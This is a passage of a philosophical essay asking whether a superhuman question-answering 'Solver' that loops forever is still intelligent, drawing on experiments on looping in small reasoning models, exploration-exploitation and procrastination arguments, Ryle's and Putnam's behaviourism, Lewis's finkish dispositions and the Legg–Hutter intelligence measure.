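- OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of responses, against 4% for its teacher.
- The same small model looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest.

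Raising the temperature largely removed the loops. Smaller models loop more, and most models loop more on harder problems, which seems to support the view that looping indicates weakness. But the version of a model that is better at mathematics can also be the one that gets stuck. Reasoning models often looped heavily where the ordinary chat versions of the same models hardly looped at all. Training in long chains of thought has brought large gains in competition mathematics, but it also teaches models to backtrack and restate things, which gives them more opportunities to loop.

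In one example, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to pair the letters A to L into six two-letter words and find the chance that the alphabetically last word contains G. It counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept rederiving the fact that each word is a sorted pair, and finally repeated one statement of that fact endlessly. When Pipis and colleagues gave the teacher model the same text up to the start of the final loop, the teacher continued from there and made progress. On another problem, the small model made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake, several times.

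To find out how such loops arise, they trained small networks on a maze. The start leads to a junction, where five paths branch off to five endpoints, one of which is the goal. In the training examples, a walker moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. A network that learned this perfectly and always took the most likely step would go straight to the goal.

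But choosing the right path at the junction is hard to learn. A network that can't tell the five paths apart splits the 0.7 probability evenly among them, giving each 0.14. Jumping back still has probability 0.3, so it is the most likely step, and at temperature 0 the network goes from the start to the junction and back again. In general, if the easy step has probability p and the network can't tell n harder steps apart, each harder step gets (1 − p)/n, and the easy step becomes the most likely once n is large enough.

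The trained network reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases at temperature 0, while a random guess at the junction would succeed in 20%. Adding randomness shortened the loops but raised success only to about the level of guessing. Here the loop was a sign that the network had not learned which path to take, and changing the temperature could not correct that.

A second experiment came out differently. In its training examples, the walker tries a path at random, returns to the start if it reaches the wrong endpoint, and tries again, so there is nothing hard to learn. The trained network gave each path close to its correct probability of 0.2, but it tended to favour the same paths slightly on every visit to the junction. At temperature 0, that was enough to send it down a favoured path nearly twelve times on average, and it reached the goal in 44% of cases. With some randomness, the same network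 succeeded in about 99% of cases without further training. An observer who judged it by its loops would have badly underestimated what it had learned.

The researchers also trained a network on examples in which the walker was slightly less likely to choose paths it had already tried. At temperature 0, this network never revisited a path and always reached the goal. This is perhaps the closest thing in the study to Clark's boredom, and it supports Powell's account of boredom because the goal stayed the same throughout.

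When a language model is left to run on its own, each repetition of a piece of text makes it more confident that the same text comes next, which is closer to the opposite of boredom. In the first maze, one endless loop per thousand training examples was enough to produce this effect. The more times the network had jumped back to the start, the more likely it was to do so again. A mind of this kind would find a loop harder to leave the longer it had been in it.

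These rates are weak evidence of how often today's strongest systems loop. The models tested were small by current standards, and developers already recommend running such models at temperatures high enough to avoid the problem. Pipis and colleagues conjecture that a model of any size may loop if a problem is hard enough for it.

### Can a permanent failure be a mere blind spot?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that we should expect this mixture of ability and absurd failure. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Because there are very many goals and environments, and no neutral way to weigh them against each other, they deny that anyone can rank all intelligent beings on a single line. An AI may be superhuman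 at some things and hopeless at others that most people find easy. They call this "strange intelligence", in contrast to the familiar kind that people have.

Their main example is an image classifier that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle. No human would make this mistake, but on their view it shows only that the system has a blind spot. It might show that the system was far below us if intelligence lay on a single scale. People have blind spots too. A being immune to optical illusions might find our mistakes just as ridiculous, but we don't take them as evidence that we lack general intelligence. So a bizarre failure does not, on its own, show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

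This seems right about the wasp and about the model that got stuck on pairs of letters. It also answers the argument that the Solver's loop would discredit its earlier answers. Those answers were better than any expert's, and a failure at step T+1 cannot make them worse. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel would be less happy with the word "superintelligence", since they want to drop the whole scale from narrow AI to superintelligence. But a system that beats people at *almost* all tasks can have a blind spot as well.)

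A permanent loop is harder to excuse than an optical illusion, because someone fooled by an illusion can still do arithmetic afterwards. Suppose one question in a million traps the Solver. If it has a timer, it loses an hour on that question and answers the other 999,999 correctly, and it can continue at that rate forever. If it has no timer, the chance that it is still answering after n questions is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which is about 37% after a million questions and 0.005% after ten million. In the long run, it fails to answer nearly every question. Yet both Solvers get stuck on the same questions, and a test of a thousand questions would almost never reveal a difference between them.

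Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not discuss endless failures, and their definition can be read in two ways here. They remark that success at a type of task need not come on the first try, which helps a system that recovers but not one that never gets a second try. But they also think it unfair to put a server with a language model in the desert without power and then blame the model for doing nothing, and they point out that people would fail at almost everything in the deep sea. Perhaps question T+1 is likewise a situation in which the Solver cannot function, and we should judge it by what it does elsewhere.

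The comparison with the server is imperfect because the server lacks something that its surroundings should supply, while the stuck Solver has power, memory and a question, and fails because of its own program. The deep-sea comparison is closer, since the diver's own body fails. Drowning does not show that human beings are unintelligent, but nobody would say that a drowned diver is still intelligent. The blind-spot argument is therefore better support for calling the Solver intelligent up to step T than for calling it intelligent a trillion steps later.

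It also matters whether the mind can never tell that an attempt is failing or misses it in only one case. Nearly every difficult task requires noticing failure, so a mind that could never do it would hardly have become superhuman. But a mind that notices in every case but one could differ from a mind that never gets stuck only by lacking a timer, which any programmer could add in a minute. It is hard to believe that so small a difference in design separates a superhuman intelligence from something with no intelligence at all.

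## Can doing the same thing forever be the intelligent choice?

Boredom can rescue a mind that is stuck, but the Solver might print zeros forever because it has compared its options and found nothing better. Yudkowsky (2009), in *In Praise of Boredom*, argues that many people's feeling that a superior mind couldn't bear this reflects a human value, not a requirement of intelligence. He thinks a mind could be extremely capable without boredom, but he ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the qualities without which the future would lose most of its value.

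### What boredom is for

People don't get bored with everything they repeat. Nobody wants more variety in the laws of physics, and few people tire of breathing. Yudkowsky thinks people also shouldn't get bored with very general activities, such as learning from evidence. He imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys every game as a new one until it gains access to its own code and sees the same position evaluator and sorting routine run again and again. It would be a mistake for the program to get bored with thinking because of this. The novelty people want lies between such general processes and trivial details. It comes from new games and new problems, not from a video game level with slightly different colours.

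Every agent that learns from experience has to divide its time between exploring, which means trying things to find out how good they are, and exploiting, which means using the best thing it has found. Yudkowsky argues that a rational agent doesn't need boredom to make it explore. Evolution may have given our ancestors boredom because it made them explore, but people now want novelty for its own sake, much as they enjoy sex while using birth control. An agent that only wanted paperclips would put some resources into exploring, only to find better ways to make paperclips, and use the best known method for the rest. As the search yielded less, the agent would spend less time thinking and more time making paperclips the same way over and over.

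Psychologists also describe boredom as a useful signal. *Same Same but Different* (Wolff, Radtke and Martarelli) proposes that boredom arises when rewards no longer differ from what a person expects, and that it may have evolved to drive exploration. *In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) describes it as a signal that a person has left a "Goldilocks" zone of mental engagement. Both accounts are about humans and fit Yudkowsky's view of where boredom came from, but an agent that can calculate whether exploring is worthwhile may not need boredom to make it explore.

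One commenter on Yudkowsky's post, whom others addressed as Robin, doubted that even humans value novelty in this way. Robin argued that plenty of people are happy to keep winning by the same method year after year, and that they want a new car mainly for status. Someone replied that such lives are more varied than they look from a distance. If Robin is right, Yudkowsky has described only his own taste, and that would strengthen the case that intelligence doesn't require boredom.

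Another commenter argued that boredom is useful to every efficient searcher, because repeatedly sampling the same small region of a large unexplored space is wasteful. On this view, the paperclip maximiser stops exploring only because Yudkowsky chose an example with nothing left to find. But both sides expect a good searcher to avoid repetition while much remains unexplored and to accept it afterwards. They differ over whether to call that avoidance boredom, and perhaps over how soon a real agent would run out of things worth trying.

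Other commenters proposed that people don't get bored with anything that serves a further goal. Players of Super Mario don't tire of the jump button as long as jumping helps them advance. Another suggestion was that boredom makes people rotate among their goals so that they don't neglect any for long. A Solver that wanted only zeros would have no other goals to neglect, so under either proposal it would have no reason to get bored.

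### The quarrel over pi

A similar dispute began with Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence that wants only to calculate the decimal places of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, from April 2012, Goertzel objected that Bostrom gave no evidence for this. He wrote that computing pi may not need a superintelligence, so it may be a very unlikely goal for one. He expected that the goal would probably be "subverted" once the machine had to deal with the real world, and that the machine would turn to something less idiotic.

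One commenter took this to mean that a superintelligence would get bored, and replied that pi is a terrible example because real people happily spend their lives looking for patterns in its digits, inventing faster algorithms and building supercomputers to run them. Another commenter correctly pointed out that Goertzel had never mentioned boredom, a word his critic had introduced.

Goertzel didn't explain what would subvert the goal. A commenter on the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue* suggested that the machine's makers or the government might shut it down, since silly goals attract no funding. That may be a good prediction, but it concerns the people around the machine, not its mind. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied AI safety, asked why an intelligent system would decide that its goal was stupid and change it, when keeping a goal usually helps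 to achieve it. A mind that wants digits of pi can predict that it will compute fewer of them if it gets bored, so getting bored would be a bad outcome by its present goal.

In his next reply, Goertzel disputed how many goals this reasoning covers. He also doubted that anyone could usefully describe a superhuman mind as optimising anything, and compared doing so to a dog seeing a human as an "eating and mating power". He may be right that we would misunderstand most of what such a mind did, but that doesn't explain why it would give up pi. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal can exist, both as idealised agents too impractical to build and as physically possible machines. If so, some possible superintelligence would never give up pi.

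The argument that pi is endlessly interesting does little to defend the Solver. A mathematician who studies pi does varied work, but a program that only prints the digits is a trivial loop, like one that counts upwards forever. A row of zeros doesn't even have patterns to look for. The Solver has to be defended on the grounds that repetition serves its goal.

### When trying something new isn't worth it

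Suppose the Solver has one option that always gives a reward of 0.6 per step and another that it has never tried. The untried option has a probability of 0.01 of giving a reward of 1 at every step, and otherwise gives 0 at every step. A single trial would reveal which. The Solver discounts future rewards by the factor γ.

If it sticks with the known option, its total is 0.6/(1 − γ). If it tries the other one, there are two cases:

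- With probability 0.01, it gets 1 now and stays with the new option, for a total of 1/(1 − γ).
- With probability 0.99, it gets 0 now and then goes back to the known option, for a total of 0.6γ/(1 − γ).

After multiplying everything by (1 − γ), trying is worth it only if

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.6 × γ ≥ 0.6

At γ = 0.99, the left side is about 0.598, so the Solver should never try the new option. At γ = 0.999, the left side is about 0.603, so the Solver should try it. The better choice changes at about γ = 0.9933.

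A trial is worthwhile only if its later gains exceed its immediate loss. On average, a trial loses 0.59 at once and adds 0.004 at every later step, because it has a one in a hundred chance of gaining 0.4 per step. Those later gains are worth 0.396 in total when γ = 0.99, which is less than the loss, but 3.996 when γ = 0.999, which is more.

Yudkowsky wonders in passing whether people tolerate repetition better as they get older because they have less time left to use what they discover. The same numbers illustrate this idea, since without discounting, a Solver should make the trial if it has at least 149 steps left but not if it has fewer.

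The impatient Solver avoids the new option, so it learns nothing about it. It therefore faces the same comparison at every step and makes the same choice forever. In one case in a hundred, it gets 0.6 at every step when the new option would have given it 1. Even then, it has chosen correctly given what it knew. The patient Solver tries the new option once, and 99 times in 100 it then also repeats the known option forever.

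An ideal learner can end up doing the same thing forever even after experimenting. In *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974), the economist Michael Rothschild considered a seller who chooses among a few prices without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each one. The seller learns from every sale or refusal, and discounts future profit. Rothschild showed that a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the true probabilities, and can settle permanently on a price that isn't the most profitable.

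A short run of bad luck can lead an ideal learner to abandon the better option forever. Suppose the untried option is equally likely to be good, giving a reward of 1 on 90% of steps, or bad, giving a reward of 1 on only 10%. The known option still gives 0.6, and γ is 0.99. The Solver should try the new option, and try it again if the first attempt gives nothing. After two failures in a row, the probability that the option is good has fallen to about 1.2%. Another trial would then lose more reward on average than it would gain, so the Solver should return to the known option permanently. But a good option will fail on both of the first two attempts 1% of the time.

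In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) explains why such errors tend to be underestimates. A learner who overrates an option keeps using it and discovers the mistake, but one who underrates it avoids it and never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. Denrell proves that this bias, called the hot stove effect, remains even if the learner just uses the disfavoured option less often. So a mind can spend eternity on the worse of two options without having reasoned badly. One that kept experimenting until it was certain would do worse on average, by its own measure.

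### Putting it off forever

A series of decisions can also look sensible one at a time and still add up to a failure. The procrastination paradox concerns an endless line of agents, one for each step, which might be a single machine at successive moments. Each agent can press a button or leave it alone. They all want somebody to press it at least once, no matter when. They all follow the same rule, which is to press the button unless they can prove that a later agent will. The first agent reasons like this:

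1. The second agent follows the same rule, so it will either press the button or prove that a later agent will.
2. Whatever the second agent proves is true.
3. In either case, then, somebody after the first agent will press the button.
4. The first agent can therefore leave it alone.

Each later agent can reason the same way about the next one, so nobody ever presses the button. If the Solver printed 0 to mean "the next step will deal with this question", it might print zeros forever while believing at every step that it had proved an answer was coming.

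The rule works with only ten agents, because the tenth has nobody to rely on and presses the button, so the other nine were right to leave it. In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith find that rational agents tend to delay when they need to complete a fixed amount of unpleasant work within a fixed number of steps. Delay can be harmless when there is a deadline, because an agent with ten steps to do three steps of work can wait for seven. An endless line has no last agent, so no agent ever has to press the button.

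An agent can't take the second step of the argument for granted, even though all the agents use the same methods of proof. Weaver (2013) explains why in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. Suppose a machine reasons within a formal system S, a fixed set of axioms and rules that covers ordinary arithmetic. It builds an assistant that also reasons within S, and the assistant reports a proof of a statement A. The machine now knows that S proves A, but to conclude that A is true, it needs the principle "if S proves A, then A". By Löb's theorem, a consistent S can prove this principle only for statements that it can prove anyway. The machine therefore has to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though it already knows that the check will succeed.

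Agents that reason in this way avoid the paradox, but they can't trust even an exact copy of themselves. Letting them trust without limit brings the paradox back. In any computable, endless sequence of theories that cover arithmetic, if each theory proves that all the next one's theorems are true, then every theory also proves something false about the whole numbers. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes research on such agents as a study of how they can reason about their successors while avoiding both inconsistency and conservatism.

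Weaver's own repair replaces truth with a weaker notion called assertibility, which roughly means that a statement has a perfect justification. His system can always infer "A is assertible" from "A", but it has no general rule for inferring "A" from "A is assertible". It can then prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and a designer can let the machine act on assertible statements as well as proved ones. Weaver shows that if the original system is sound, the extended one never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. This should also prevent procrastination. If nobody were ever going to press the button, the agents could not prove that somebody would, so by their own rule one of them would press it.

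A countdown is simpler, though its starting number is arbitrary. If the agents can pass the job on at most a hundred times, somebody has to press the button when the count reaches zero.

Discounting also helps, because it makes pressing the button now worth more than pressing it later, unless the reward for waiting grows fast enough to compensate. Suppose pressing the button at step t gives a reward of t. Without discounting, an agent always gains by waiting one more step, so it never presses. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the agent gains nothing by waiting beyond about ten steps. But if the reward doubles at every step, each wait multiplies its discounted value by 1.8, and the agent again waits forever. Since there is then no best time to press, a sensible agent has to settle for a good time.

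Replacing proof with probability doesn't by itself stop the agents from putting off the button forever. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust* that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent that reasons in probabilities escapes that obstacle to trusting its successors. But each agent in the line could still be certain that a later one will press the button, and no observation at any step would contradict this. An agent with even a slight doubt would do better to press the button itself.

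Demski and colleagues also give a simpler example in which each choice is right on its own but the combination is wrong. An agent chooses between a red and a green button. Somebody then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability q, its expected payoff in dollars is 5q for red and 10(1 − q) for green, so red is better whenever q is above 2/3. An agent with that belief in both rounds chooses red twice and gets $5 instead of $10.

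An agent that compares whole policies chooses green twice. It would also handle the endless line, because never pressing scores 0 and pressing at the first step scores 1. But Demski and colleagues point out that no powerful agent could realistically work out its response to every situation in a single computation. They also prove a basic result about self-trust for agents that choose one action at a time, but only under what they call the "bold and unjustifiable" assumption that the agent is not in a trap like the one with the red button.

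### Going round in circles

Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and moves to an option it prefers whenever it can. It will go from A to B to C and back to A, then repeat the cycle, even though each move is an improvement by its own standards. If it pays a cent for each move, it loses three cents per lap and gains nothing lasting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses how problematic preferences can lead to a series of decisions that serves a person's larger concerns very badly.

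No utility function that gives each of the three options a fixed number can represent these preferences, because B's number would have to be higher than A's, C's higher than B's, and A's higher than C's, which would make A's number higher than itself. Unlike the procrastinating agents, which had a consistent goal but were wrong about what would happen later, the circling agent can keep moving even if it predicts its whole future correctly.

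The agent could change its preferences so that they form a ranking. If it no longer preferred A to C, it would go to C and stay there, though it may be hard to say which preference it should drop. If it keeps all three, it can look ahead and see that going to B will lead to C and then back to A, with three cents lost. But it still prefers B to A, so foresight may not help unless it can also stick to a plan, such as going to B and then refusing C.

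An agent that moves in circles may not have cyclic preferences. Somebody who owns three houses might move to the next one each season because they enjoy the change and think it's worth the cost of moving. Similarly, a utility function could score moves instead of places, giving 1 for going from A to B, from B to C or from C to A, and 0 for staying put. An agent with that utility function would do best by circling forever. Its moves could exactly match those of an agent with cyclic preferences, but it would have no reason to want a plan that ended the circling.

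### Does the loop serve the goal, and would the agent leave it?

One test of any loop is whether it serves the agent's own goal, given what the agent could know. The unlucky learner who settles on the worse option passes this test, while the procrastinating agents and the agent with cyclic preferences fail it.

Passing this test isn't sufficient for intelligence, since even the two-line program that prints zeros can serve a goal perfectly. It also matters whether the agent would leave the loop if circumstances changed. The impatient Solver would leave if the known option's payment fell from 0.6 to 0.5, because the trial would then be just worth making even at γ = 0.99, since 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.99 is slightly more than 0.5. A Solver that printed zeros because each zero earned a point would switch to ones if they began to earn two points each, but the two-line program would go on printing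 zeros.

Being ready to leave a loop when circumstances change isn't enough to make staying in it intelligent either. A procrastinating agent would press the button if it learned that no agents came after it, and the circling agent would stop at A if somebody took B away, but their loops still serve them badly.

Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser passes the first part of the test, but the second part is less clear because it spends less and less time thinking. If it ever stopped thinking, it could no longer leave its loop. Whether it should stop depends on how sure it can be that no better option will appear. Suppose its loop gives a reward of 0.6 per step and each check for new options reduces its reward by 0.001. Finding an option that gives 1 per step would add 40 to its total discounted reward at γ = 0.99, so a check is worthwhile if the chance of finding one is above 1 in 40,000. A maximiser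 would need to be very confident before it stopped checking, and until then its loop would include some thinking even if its output never changed.

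## What does a behaviourist account say about the looping mind?

A maximiser that still checks for better options and a two-line program can print the same endless row of zeros. They differ only in what they would print if something changed, and behaviourists can disagree about whether that matters. On one version of behaviourism, only actual behaviour counts, so a system is intelligent while it behaves intelligently. On the other, dispositions count, meaning what the system would do in various circumstances, even if they never arise.

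### Judging by actual behaviour

If actual behaviour is all that counts, the Solver stops being intelligent at step T+1. The view's main attraction is that anyone can check this from the printout. But it implies that a physicist stops being intelligent whenever she falls asleep, and that the Solver stopped being intelligent whenever it paused between questions.

Judging a longer stretch of behaviour avoids this, but someone has to choose the stretch. Suppose a system counts as intelligent if at least half of its output so far is good. The Solver then stops counting as intelligent just after step 2T, when the zeros begin to outnumber the answers, although nothing new happens inside it at that step. If only the last thousand outputs count, it stops counting as intelligent about 500 steps into the loop.

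A system's actual behaviour can also make it look more intelligent than it is. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, describes a drunkard at a chessboard who makes the one move that upsets his opponent's plan. The spectators attribute it to luck if most of his other moves break the rules and he couldn't explain this one. Similarly, a parrot might squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after somebody has stated premises that imply it, but nobody calls the parrot logical.

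### Judging by dispositions

Ryle concludes that to judge whether a performance is intelligent, we have to look beyond it to what else the person can do and tends to do, not to a hidden process behind it. A soldier who hits the bull's-eye by skill can get on or near it again when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and he can advise his neighbour. We can't tell from a single shot whether he has this skill, but we usually can from a modest variety of performances.

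Intelligence is therefore a disposition, somewhat like the brittleness of glass. A glass can be brittle without ever breaking, because "brittle" describes what would happen if something struck it. Intelligence differs from brittleness in having indefinitely many kinds of exercise, so no single "if" sentence captures it. (Philosophers usually read Ryle as a behaviourist, but that is an interpretation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, he "is thought to have" argued for the doctrine.)

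Ryle distinguishes mere habit, in which each performance is a replica of the one before, from intelligent practice, in which each performance is modified by earlier ones. The Solver's output seems to be mere habit, since every zero is a replica of the last. But Ryle also describes a clown who trips and tumbles just as clumsy people do, except on purpose, after much rehearsal and at the right moment. The clown's tumbling shows skill even though it looks like clumsiness, so printing a zero might also be a skilled performance. That depends on whether the Solver would print something else if zeros stopped serving its purpose.

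On this version, a Solver that would respond well to different rewards and questions can be intelligent throughout the loop, but the two-line program can't.

Some philosophers also read Alan Turing as a behaviourist, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him as one. In 1950 he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that there is no single Turing Test but a variety of similar tests whose results depend on the judge and the conditions. A judge having a friendly chat may accept a machine that an expert probing it aggressively would reject. Turing's game also has no rule about when to hold the conversation, so the Solver might satisfy both judges in a five-minute conversation that ended before step T, but would satisfy neither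 in one that began afterwards.

### A sleeper, a paralysed genius and the super-spartans

If a genius doesn't answer a question because she is asleep, that is poor evidence against her intelligence. In a later chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle considers a sleeper who knows French. Saying that he knows French means, roughly, that he would respond sensibly if somebody addressed him in French. But we don't take back the claim when he fails to respond because he is asleep, absent-minded, drunk or in a panic. We expect only that he will usually cope pretty well with most ordinary tasks that involve French.

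"Ordinarily" is harder to apply to the Solver than to the sleeper. The sleeper will wake up, and he has nearly all his conversations while awake, so being awake is clearly the normal condition for testing his French. The Solver answers questions for T steps and then prints zeros forever. A behaviourist could call the first T steps normal because the Solver's makers built it to answer questions, or call the loop normal because it lasts longer.

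Ryle allows dispositions to end. He points out that we can say a man was a smoker for a year, or that some rubber began to lose its elasticity last summer. So someone who thinks the loop destroyed the Solver's intelligence can still say that it used to be intelligent, and needn't take back anything about its first T answers.

A paralysed genius is a harder case, because waking her won't help. Suppose she is fully conscious and solving a problem in her head, but can't move a muscle. If an implant could turn her intended words into speech, she would answer brilliantly, so a behaviourist can say she has the disposition as long as fitting an implant is a fair way to test for it. The stuck Solver isn't quite like her, because its own method of answering has failed, whereas she can still think and has only lost her means of output.

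The best-known case of this sort comes from *Brains and Behavior*, in which Putnam (1965) imagines a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain and dislike it, but have trained themselves never to wince or scream. They still admit to pain in pleasant, calm voices. In a further story, the inhabitants of the "X-world" have suppressed even talk of pain, and pretend not to know what the word means. If these stories make sense, the statement that somebody is in pain implies nothing about their behaviour, not even their probable behaviour. Putnam compares pain to a disease such as polio, which normally causes certain symptoms but isn't identical to them.

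A behaviourist might answer that nobody could ever tell an X-worlder from somebody who felt no pain, so the story has no content. Putnam replies that we might tell them apart by examining their brains, though not by their behaviour. Suppose brains give off waves that a simple code turns into English, and in ordinary people the result matches their thoughts. If the same code turned an X-worlder's waves into "This pain is intolerable", chance would be a very poor explanation. Later evidence might still overturn the conclusion that the X-worlder is in pain, for example if a second kind of wave decoded into a boast about having fooled us.

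*Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* defends a weaker behaviourism, which requires only that being in pain make some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave. Behaviourists have mostly not held that everyone in pain is disposed to moan. Putnam himself imagines converting a super-spartan, who then begins to show pain in the normal way. Such a conversion might reveal the difference in disposition.

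A spartan Solver would work out the correct answer to every question and then print 0 on principle. An engineer who read its memory would find each answer in plain English just before the 0 appeared. It would be hard to deny that this Solver is intelligent, and a behaviourist who counts dispositions may not have to, because the Solver would print the correct answers if somebody persuaded it to give up its principle.

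Suppose, though, that nothing could persuade the Solver. A behaviourist could count the contents of its memory as output, but that extends "behaviour" to events inside the machine. Otherwise, the behaviourist must deny that this Solver is intelligent. This denial is less absurd than denying that the X-worlders feel pain, because pain is a feeling and intelligence is, at least partly, an ability to do things. But working out a proof in silence is also doing something, so the case still counts against a behaviourist who looks only at the printed output.

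### Masked and finkish dispositions

These cases are examples of a general problem about dispositions. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) states what he calls the simple conditional analysis, on which a thing is disposed to give a particular response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent that stimulus. He credits the philosopher C. B. Martin with refuting this analysis.

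A finkish disposition is one that would vanish as soon as it was tested. In one of Lewis's examples, a sorcerer does nothing to a fragile glass but resolves to cast a spell that instantly makes it unbreakable if anything ever strikes it. The glass is fragile, since it is exactly like every other glass from the same production line, but it wouldn't break if struck. Similarly, a live wire may be able to electrocute people even though a fast circuit breaker would cut the current as soon as anybody touched it.

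The lack of a disposition can be finkish too. A tough glass might become fragile the moment something struck it, and then break. It wasn't fragile beforehand, even though it would have broken if struck.

A masked disposition, by contrast, stays in place while something blocks its effect. A fragile glass in thick packing doesn't break when somebody drops the box, but the glass is still fragile.

The Solver's loop could involve any of these, depending on what is going on behind the zeros:

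- **Stuck:** Question T+1 blocks a program that is otherwise intact. The Solver's disposition to answer questions is masked.
- **Guarded:** The Solver is idling and printing zeros, and a separate guard program will erase its code as soon as a new question arrives. Its disposition to answer is finkish.
- **Overwritten:** Only the two-line loop remains. The disposition has gone, and nothing is left to mask.
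- **Restorable:** Only the two-line loop is running, but a separate program will reload the old Solver as soon as a question arrives. The loop's lack of the disposition is finkish.

Questioning each Solver gives misleading results. The stuck and guarded Solvers fail even though each still contains something that could answer, and the restorable one passes although the program running when the question arrived could not have answered it. If the overwritten Solver lost its code because a particular question arrived, its disposition to answer that question was finkish until then. At every earlier step, the Solver would have had the ability to answer, but asking the question would have destroyed that ability.

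Lewis repairs the analysis by looking at what causes the response. Fragile glass has some property that, together with a blow, causes it to break. The sorcerer's glass counts as fragile because it has such a property and would break if it were struck and kept that property for long enough. For the guarded Solver, the property is roughly having a working program. If it received a question and kept the program, it would answer, whereas the overwritten Solver no longer has such a program.

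The repair doesn't help with the stuck Solver because it deals with finkish dispositions but not masked ones, as Schlosser points out in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*. Like the packed glass, which keeps its structure when somebody drops it but doesn't break, the stuck Solver keeps its program but doesn't answer.

The stuck Solver also differs from the packed glass because part of the obstacle is inside the Solver, while the packing and the sorcerer are both outside the glass. Lewis can show that the sorcerer's glass is fragile by pointing to an identical, unprotected glass that would break, but an identical copy of the stuck Solver would also be stuck.

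Philosophers disagree about whether a mask can be internal to the thing that has the disposition. If it can't, a Solver stuck because of an internal fault has no disposition left to mask. If it always can, then any large enough computer is a genius whose present software masks its talents, which is absurd. A middle view seems best, on which a small fault in an otherwise working program can be a mask but the absence of the program can't. That view is hard to state without describing what is inside the machine.

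### The Legg–Hutter measure

One way to avoid arguments over what "would" means is to replace them with a formula. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turn it into what is probably the strictest behavioural definition available:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

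The symbols have the following meanings:

- **π** is the agent's policy, which may give a probability for each possible next action instead of naming one.
- **μ** is an environment. For every history, it gives the probability of each next observation and reward. The goal is always to collect reward, so the environment sets the task by deciding what to reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
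- **V(π, μ)** is the expected total reward that the agent collects in that environment, from the first step onwards. It lies between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
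- **Υ(π)**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Simple environments therefore count for more, even if they are large. For example, a string of a trillion zeros has a very low K, because a short program can print 0 a trillion times. Legg and Hutter weight environments this way to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

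A high score doesn't require success in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. Answering "yes" wins the note and answering "no" loses it. After a dozen rounds, an intelligent player will keep answering "yes", but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots the player for that answer. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive by accident. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, and because the formula combines results from many environments, one unusual environment has little effect on the score.

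Legg and Hutter's formula ignores the agent's inner workings, so they accept that even a machine that only looked up its answers in a gigantic table, as in Block's objection to behaviourism, would be intelligent if it scored highly. If an agent has no wish to use its intelligence, they regard that intelligence as unobservable and of no practical consequence.

The spartan Solver would therefore score badly, and so would a Solver that valued zeros for their own sake and ignored rewards. A Solver that printed zeros only where they earned reward could score extremely well. Under this measure, an agent has to pursue whatever goal the environment sets, so skill at planning for a private goal adds little to its score.

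### Scoring the Solver

Suppose that T is 1,000 and that, in some environment, each correct answer earns the same reward. The Solver's first 1,000 answers are all correct, and 0 is always wrong after that. The loop lowers the Solver's score more when the later steps carry more weight.

With a discount factor γ, the share of the total weight that falls after step T is γ^T. For γ = 0.99, this is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004, so eternity in the loop costs the Solver 0.004% of its possible score. It would secure half of the possible score by answering just 69 questions. Other ways of weighting the steps give very different results:

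| How the scorer weights the steps | Share of the weight that falls on the zeros |
|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 0.00004 |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.37 |
| γ = 0.9999 | 0.90 |
| Step i has weight 1/i² | 0.0006 |
| Only the long-run average counts | 1 |
| Scoring starts at step 1,001 | 1 |

For any discount factor below 1, a loop that starts late enough barely lowers the Solver's total score, but whenever the loop starts, a discount factor close enough to 1 makes the Solver lose almost all of the score it could have earned. If only the long-run average counts, the starting point makes no difference. A Solver that answers the first thousand questions perfectly and then loops has an average of 0.001 after a million steps, and the average keeps falling towards zero.

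Legg and Hutter reject a fixed discount factor for a similar reason. With γ = 0.95, an agent barely plans more than about 20 steps ahead, and any fixed horizon is too short for some task. They consider the 1/i² weighting, under which an agent looks further ahead as it gets older, but settle on something simpler. They require the total reward in every environment to be at most 1 and allow rewards to come at any time.

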